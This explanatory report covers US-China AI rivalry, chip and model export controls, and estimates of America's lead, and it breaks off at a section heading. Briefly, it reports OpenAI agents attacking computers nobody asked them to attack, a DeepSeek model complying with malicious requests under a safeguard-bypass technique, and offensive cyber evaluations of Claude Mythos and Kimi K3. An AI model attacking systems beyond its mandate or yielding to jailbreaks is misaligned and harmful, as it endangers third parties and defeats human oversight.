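# US-China competition and AI nonproliferation: whether rivalry should shape the controls, and how Washington gets other countries to follow

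## What does nonproliferation mean for AI?

AI nonproliferation is policy meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities, or the means to build them, from spreading to more actors. The term comes from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how scholars adapted the nuclear field's method of restricting a technology's physical inputs where only a few suppliers exist. The United States began applying this method to AI on a large scale in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In June 2026 it used the same body of law to restrict two AI models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted those restrictions on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

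Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train them on thousands of specialised chips, which adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The computing power that chips supply for training and running models is called compute. A government that wants to limit who has a frontier model can try to control the chips and the machines that make them, the weights, or access to the model while it runs on somebody else's computers.

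On 22 September 2026 President Trump said that official documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Walker reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026). A week later he signed an executive order to that effect. The order, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes at length, gives "super intelligence" and "SI" the meaning that federal law already gives to "artificial intelligence", so the new term covers ordinary software as well as frontier models. Researchers use "superintelligence", one word, for a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

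### How an export control works

An export control requires a government licence to transfer goods, software or knowledge to a foreign country or person. For AI, the main licensing agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. It decides whether to license a transaction by weighing the item, the buyer, the destination and the intended use. The Entity List names companies, institutions and people, including the Chinese firm Huawei, to whom nobody may send controlled American items without a licence. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. The foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology.

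*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, explains how the October 2022 rules combined several of these tools. BIS added four entries to its list of controlled items, covering high-performance chips and related manufacturing equipment and software. It required a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods if the buyer meant to use them to make advanced chips in China. It also told American citizens and companies that they needed a licence to give any help with such production.

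### Chips, weights and access

Chips are the easiest of the three to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could use computing power to regulate AI, compares the inputs and outputs of AI training by how easily an authority can detect them, restrict access to them and measure them, and by how few suppliers they come from. Computing power rates high on all four. At the time of the study, a large AI cluster held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would need more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Installations of that size show up in satellite images and in power and building permits. Nobody can copy a chip without a factory, and while one customer is using a chip, another cannot.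 Customs officers can inspect and hold chips at a border, although smugglers can disguise them or send them through a third country.

Chipmaking machines are even easier to track than chips. There are far fewer of them, only a handful of firms make them, and chip factories still need components and spare parts for the machines after buying them.

Chip controls still leave two gaps. The first is remote access. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so a customer can use a chip that never leaves its data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies close this gap by verifying customers, keeping records and cutting off those who break the rules, and presents this as more precise than a ban on chip exports. The second gap is research that needs few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the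 algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. It found that developers could have worked out about half of those advances on fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent, and Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster that small. Chip controls restrict training at scale, where many promising ideas fail, but do much less to stop developers from coming up with new ones.

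A model's weights are a computer file, which makes them hard to control at a border. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates a trained model low on detectability and measurability, and medium on excludability because a company can keep its weights on guarded servers. If a thief or a disloyal employee gets the file out, copying it costs almost nothing. If the company publishes it, as developers of open-weight models do, it cannot be recalled. Running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, a tiny fraction of what training requires, so the authorities would struggle even to find out who was using it. The same study notes that the American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict RSA, a published encryption algorithm.

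In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, to any country (summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*). The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria. The Trump administration withdrew the rule later that year.

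Developers can cut off access to a model, which nobody can do with a shipped chip or a leaked file. Most users of a frontier model never hold its weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, often through an API (a channel by which one program calls another). The developer can refuse or close an account, and it can switch off the whole service in an afternoon. But it cannot easily sort its users by nationality. The June 2026 order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person used the two models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Anthropic answered that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone. Business customers face a similar difficulty. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic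 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a firm's internal tools may pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model even if the employee never logs in to it.

Lawyers have not settled what counts as the export in such a case. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the weights stay in the United States while companies sell the capability worldwide. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself. Customers who collect enough of a model's outputs may not need its weights, because they can train another model on those outputs and gain lasting access to some of the stronger model's abilities. This technique is called distillation.

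### Who holds the chokepoints

Most of the policy has focused on chips because they are the easiest of these things to control. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. The AI chip supply chain has several, in different countries.

American companies design most advanced AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI processors at over 90 percent, based on figures from 2021 to 2023. The leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American too. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market for more advanced chips, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest.

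TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC's most advanced production lines need. These machines use light of very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor cannot appear quickly. Japan makes other equipment that chip factories need, and in 2023 its government announced licence requirements for 23 types of it. South Korea is strongest in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits in the same package as an AI processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. CSIS also counts Germany among the countries that hold chokepoints.

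The AI chip supply chain is unusually narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares it with the trade in nuclear goods. Many steps in the AI chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59. By that measure, AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. But the firms are under the jurisdiction of at least five governments, and the United States can restrict only some of the steps by itself. After the October 2022 rules, an American official conceded to Reuters that unilateral controls would become less effective over time unless other countries joined. China is also trying to build its own supply chain, and Scher already lists the Chinese manufacturer SMIC among the few companies that can make cutting-edge chips.

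### Two aims under one word

People who call for AI nonproliferation may want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, criminals and unstable states, or to deny them to a rival great power, which in American policy means China.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the term "nonproliferation" only to terrorists and other rogue actors. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI.) Its main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The paper warns that a similar group could make a pathogen with guidance from a capable AI. For rival states it recommends deterrence, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a great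 power will not let itself be shut out of such an important technology.

American officials have mostly used chip controls to stay ahead of China. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." BIS also adapted an older nonproliferation rule to this purpose. The rule restricted help from American citizens and companies, and had traditionally covered weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 BIS extended it to Chinese chip factories, reasoning that supporting advanced chip production could amount to supporting such weapons.

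A biological example shows how much the two aims can differ. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through engineering a dangerous virus. Washington and Beijing both have reason to keep that model from third parties, since an epidemic would not stop at either's border. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Their proposal depends on Beijing sharing this interest, which they infer from self-preservation and past cooperation over weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, China is a partner in enforcement, and the United States would want Chinese developers to secure their weights and Chinese officials to track every advanced chip in the country.

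Suppose a Chinese company wants to build a training cluster of 20,000 advanced chips. Even if it guarded its model weights perfectly and screened every customer, Washington would still object to a Chinese company having the cluster. The remedy is to keep the chips out of China, and a Chinese register of chips would help only if it exposed smuggling.

A terrorist group needs only one copy of one model and few chips to run it, while a state that wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces needs chips in very large numbers. Limiting China's supply of chips can therefore hold back its national AI industry while doing little about a dangerous model that anyone can download. The January 2025 rule also did little about such models, because it required a licence for the most advanced closed weights but not for published ones.

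Security at AI companies raises a similar choice. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, but not the best state spies. They argue that keeping out those spies could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. That trade-off is reasonable if the danger is a terrorist with a virus, but hard to accept if the goal is to stay ahead of Beijing.

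The aims do overlap. Better tracking of chips hinders smugglers whether the buyer is a militia or a Chinese laboratory, and a stolen model can pass from a state to a criminal gang. Both countries also face the danger that an AI system's makers lose control of it, which depends much less on who owns the system. So the first question is whether competition with China or the dangers both countries share should shape the controls. The second is how Washington can get other countries to follow when several of them hold supply-chain chokepoints that it does not.

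## What is the case for building the controls around competition with China?

Those who would build the controls around competition with China reason in roughly the same way, although they differ over what Washington should do with a lead once it has one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. The country that leads in AI can set the terms on which others use it.
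3. A Chinese lead would be worse for the world than an American one.
4. A shortage of compute holds back Chinese AI.
5. American allies hold many of the chokepoints in the supply of compute.
6. The United States should therefore lead a coalition that denies compute to China.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stark version of this case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AI to take over AI research and produce superintelligence about a year after matching human ability. Superintelligence would then speed up every field of science and technology, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage. He compared that advantage to nuclear weapons and used the Gulf War as a case study, according to B5Y Podcast's *Discussing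 "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). He feared that if China built superintelligence first, it might set up a totalitarian world regime that nobody could remove.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped the coalition would grow until even its adversaries were better off joining. Anthropic set out a fuller programme in *2028* (May 2026), which calls for tighter chip controls, action against distillation by Chinese companies, and the promotion of American AI abroad. Anthropic thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company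 would also profit from them because it competes with Chinese open-source models, as the Tsinghua University researcher Xiao Qian pointed out in comments reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). But he thought democracies should slow down only by as much as they lead China, a condition that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines at length. He therefore asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In 2024 he had counted on fast development at home as one source of the lead. Now that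 he would give up some of that speed, more of the lead has to come from restrictions on China.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share much of this picture of power but recommend a different policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they reserve nonproliferation for rogue actors and deal with China through deterrence and competitiveness. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state rushes to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, it threatens its rivals if it keeps control of the system and endangers every state, including itself, if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project by covertly degrading its training runs, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from making the attempt.

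Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they propose that governments tell each other how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside those centres. Competitiveness means adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces, and making advanced chips at home in case a crisis over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

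MAIM conflicts with the entente over how big a lead is desirable. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. But under MAIM, a lead that promises dominance provokes an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Their scheme has a weakness that nuclear deterrence largely lacks, because an ordinary training run may look like a bid for dominance from outside, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues say technical fixes alone will not solve problems such as setting the thresholds for retaliation and watching rival projects.

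### How well the premises hold

AI could change the balance of power. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic strength will depend on how many chips it has to run them. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure all at once would let its owner subdue rivals without upsetting the nuclear balance. An AI that located every missile submarine and mobile launcher would destroy that balance, because its owner could strike first with little fear of retaliation.

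These are forecasts, and the evidence so far supports a more modest claim. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also points to its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. With the model's help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with several months' sole use of such a model would have a real advantage, at least in cyber operations.

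Bauschard objects that advocates rarely say what a country would be leading in. One country may have the best model while the other has more AI at work in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A drone fleet also needs minerals, engineers and assembly lines. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind and putting them into robots, drones and missiles faster than the Americans do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, argues for decisive American superiority in AI, yet its *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) notes that America's nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was short-lived and gave way to decades of stalemate. AI will probably matter a great deal to national power, but nobody has shown that a lead of some months in the best models would decide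 which country holds that power.

The claim that the leader sets the terms is weaker, because a country with the best models still has to offer something that other governments want and can afford. Anthropic expects countries that adopt American AI to adopt American rules and norms too. But in its own pessimistic scenario for 2028, China wins much of the developing world with cheaper, slightly worse models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres. The two countries are already competing for those markets. NDTV reports that Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer. According to CNAS, China has outpaced the United States in developing AI tools for governing and surveillance, and exports them. CNAS also finds that developing countries distrust American warnings about catastrophic risk because they suspect that safety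 rules would hold them back.

Anthropic argues that a Chinese lead would be worse mainly because of repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the population, and some of those people may refuse. AI could replace many of them. The Chinese government has already used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance in Xinjiang, which gives this fear a basis. An American lead could also be dangerous, because it could concentrate power in very few hands. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, names the concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two major risks. The case for preferring an American lead therefore assumes that courts, elections and competitors will continue to restrain whoever holds it.

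Anthropic's other answer is that Chinese companies take less care with safety. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI laboratories had published any results of safety tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone strip out the safeguards. These findings are good evidence about misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country's companies can keep control of their own systems. The incident with OpenAI's agents involved an American company, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

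The case for chip controls depends most on the premise about compute, because the first three premises would support almost any way of staying ahead, including subsidies, better security at American laboratories or easier immigration for researchers. Relying on chip controls makes sense only if compute limits China. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who name the shortage of compute as a main constraint.

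Yet Chinese models remain closer to American ones than the difference in compute would suggest. Astral Codex Ten estimates that America has about a tenfold advantage in compute, which should be worth one to two years. Amodei says the actual lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. There are two explanations, with opposite implications for policy. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and distillation. If that is right, stricter enforcement would widen the gap. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner put more weight on skill. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), they argue that the controls pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. They add that each further increase in compute improves a model by less, so the country with more chips cannot pull away indefinitely. They think the controls have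 slowed China's progress but only delay its development of very powerful AI.

Anthropic replies that efficiency also depends on compute, because researchers find better methods by running experiments that need chips. As AI systems take over more of this research, a country with more chips should find improvements faster. This argument is plausible for methods that researchers must test at scale, but weaker for the many advances that, as Scher noted, need only a handful of chips. So the shortage of compute does constrain China, but it is unclear how many months the controls add to the US lead.

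The premise about allies describes the supply chain accurately, but the allies may not use their position as Washington wishes. China also has chokepoints. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles and drones. In a 2025 truce, Beijing guaranteed deliveries in return for lower tariffs. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has since held back from harsher steps against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and has not sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation.

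Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion also depends on a sixth, that denying China compute will not provoke something worse than a Chinese lead. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American advantage could convince Beijing that its chance to act was running out, and that it might then move against Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage in such a case. Supporters of the entente have said little about how they would reassure China while seeking a two-year lead over it.

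### A lead as time for safety

People who worry mainly about AI safety also have reason to support the controls, because a longer lead would give the leader time to be careful. Companies in a close race have less time to test their models, and governments hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. CNAS regards near-equality with an uncooperative China as dangerous for this reason.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and want to spend four months testing a new model before they build on it. If Chinese companies continue at the same speed, the Americans will still be two months ahead when the tests end. If the lead were only three months, the same tests would leave the Americans a month behind. They would then have to cut the tests short or accept the Chinese lead that the policy exists to prevent.

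If Chinese spies copied the new model's weights during the tests, the lead would vanish. For this reason, Aschenbrenner thought American safety work would be mostly irrelevant without far better security.

Each pause also uses up part of the lead. After four months of tests on one model, the remaining two months are too short for the same tests on its successor. The lead must first grow again, either because American companies speed back up or because something slows the Chinese ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both are possible if the controls slow China by more than the pauses slow America, but the controls would have to work very well. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By his estimate, the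 present lead would provide at most one of those years.

The example also treats American companies as a single group, although they compete with one another. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. A company that pauses alone may therefore face pressure to resume from American rivals sooner than from Chinese ones.

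A more basic objection is that Americans may use a longer lead to go faster. Kumari reports that President Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". If only winning matters, no lead is long enough to spend any of it on testing. CNAS wants the United States to extend its advantage as far as possible and to talk less about risks. The three policies that Anthropic recommended in May 2026 would all increase the lead, but none would require American companies to use any of it for safety.

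Defenders can reply that a lead at least makes caution possible, and that Congress can then require it. Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. This would slow companies less than a full pause of that length, because researchers could keep working with older models. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety measures in general would slow the United States too little to lose it the race, given its large advantage in compute. These replies show that the country could be careful without losing, but not that it will be. Until Congress passes such a law, how the lead is used depends on the companies and on a president who has rejected slowing down.

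Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that the Chinese threat is a weaker reason against a pause than he suggests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined it, a question whose answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

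### Competing on chips, cooperating on dangers

If the US lead cannot provide enough time, Beijing would also have to slow down, or at least help contain the worst dangers. Brundage and Werner propose a "dual-track" strategy, in which the United States would keep competing for the lead while working with China on risks that threaten both countries, such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that escape human control. They point to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow competed over nuclear weapons and reactor sales but also signed arms control agreements, supported the nonproliferation regime and set up hotlines.

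Brundage and Werner base their strategy on the view that China will have very powerful AI sooner or later. If so, the United States will eventually depend on how carefully Chinese developers behave, whatever happens to the chip controls. They want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. They argue that a Chinese leadership that felt secure would have more room to take precautions, while one that feared for its survival might neglect safety or build an enormous data centre much faster than the United States could. They also suggest that Washington pay to fix flaws in widely used open-source software, which would protect both countries.

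Anthropic and Amodei also favour talks with China, and Amodei's September essay describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. They disagree with Brundage and Werner about timing. Anthropic holds that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, because Beijing will then have more reason to bargain, whereas Brundage and Werner want to negotiate before China mobilises its industry for AI. CNAS doubts that either approach will achieve much. It rates the prospects for cooperation on catastrophic risks as medium to low, although that is the best rating among the four areas it studied.

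China's first response to Amodei's September essay gives some support to Brundage and Werner. Stan reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to slow China down. Such public statements are also bargaining positions, so they do not prove that Beijing would refuse a narrow agreement.

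One difficulty with the dual-track strategy is that China would have to tell the United States where its chips are, because Brundage and Werner expect each country to check the other's promises by tracking how it uses computing power. The United States is trying to stop China from getting more chips, and could use the same information to find smuggled ones. An agreement to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to report dangerous AI incidents would avoid this problem, because neither requires China to disclose its supply of chips.

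## How far ahead is the United States, and have the controls helped?

Amodei's proposal for slowing down depends on the size of the American lead. Most measurements published in 2026 put that lead at four to eight months, though some rankings show hardly any gap. It is harder to say how much of the lead comes from the chip controls, partly because Washington has tightened and loosened them several times.

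### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have built every model at the top of the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January.

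The four-month average measures how far the best open-weight models lag, which can differ from China's lag even though Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. It can understate China's lag when the best open-weight model comes from another country, and overstate it when the best Chinese model is closed. The four-month average also covers a shorter period than the seven-month one, so the difference between them does not show that China has been catching up.

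CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

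p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI rates AI models' ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

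CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months, and one from February 2026 in cyber tasks, a lag of four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for Chinese open-weight models, based only on cyber tasks.

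The two governments' institutes also tested Kimi K3, a larger model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models ran code of their own choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so a model can be well behind the frontier and still be able to break into a small, poorly defended company.

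Popular rankings made the race look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. In October the financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 percent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) puts the LiveBench scores at 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's.

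By late November the gap looked wider again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months.

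### Why the measurements disagree

The gap between two models' scores shrinks when a test is too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 looked nearly equal on three mathematics competitions, where DeepSeek scored between 96 and 97 percent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. The gap was much wider on two unpublished tests. DeepSeek scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 on abstract reasoning, and they scored 44 and 78 on rewriting programs in a different programming language.

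Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind, compared with eight in CAISI's tests. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Claude on the unpublished programming test. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it better at new problems. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, which is hard to reconcile with Kimi K3's cyber results. One possible explanation, from The Decoder, is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming.

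The date of a comparison also matters. Companies release models every few months, so a country looks stronger just after its own release than just after a rival's. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by mid-September. It dropped because American companies had released several new models.

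The best evidence comes from broad tests that include questions developers could not have seen, and those tests put China six to eight months behind in the spring and early summer of 2026. CAISI's estimate calls for some caution because CAISI belongs to the government that runs the controls, but Epoch AI's seven-month average agrees with it. All these figures compare released models, so they miss whatever companies in either country are using in-house. That omission matters a good deal if the fear is that a company will use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

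### How a shortage of chips slows a developer

A training run takes a roughly fixed number of calculations. Suppose an American company finishes one in three months on 20,000 new chips. A Chinese company with 20,000 chips that are half as fast needs six months. It could keep up by installing 40,000 of the slower chips, but it would pay for more machines and electricity and would have to make twice as many chips work together. A company with fewer chips can also try fewer ideas before it commits to a large run.

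Chinese laboratories also struggle to recruit researchers from the United States, partly because the shortage of compute gives researchers less freedom to experiment, Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

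Developers also need chips to serve their customers. Running a trained model is called inference, and a chip doing this cannot train the next model at the same time. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay against the controls, says that their supporters came to see inference chips as the last hardware chokepoint because AI agents depend on them. China has cheap electricity and generates about twice as much as the United States, so it can run inefficient chips, but Qian argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory remains the limit.

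Chinese companies can get around the chip shortage in several ways. The simplest is to buy before a ban, since chips keep working for years. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 before the shipments stopped, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad or make up for some of the missing compute through distillation.

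Chip smuggling is hard to measure. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggled chips could therefore be a small or large part of China's supply. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, a generation that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

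These traces are stronger evidence than rumour, but they do not prove smuggling. They show what kind of chip a developer used, and that chip may have been in a rented data centre in Malaysia, an arrangement American rules did not clearly forbid until November 2026. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials had also worried that Chinese companies were buying Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries. In May the Commerce Department issued guidance on how the licence requirement applies to such subsidiaries (Park, 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*).

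China's own chips are the alternative that could last. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The estimate Anthropic cites implies that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027, even if it makes more chips than in 2026. Software is another obstacle because most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. But DeepSeek is now moving its code to CANN, Huawei's open-source equivalent.

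Developers can also get more out of each chip. On five of seven tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the American model closest to it in ability and price. But CAISI compared the prices that developers charge, and Chinese companies are in a price war, so low prices may reflect thin margins as much as good engineering.

### Washington's reversals

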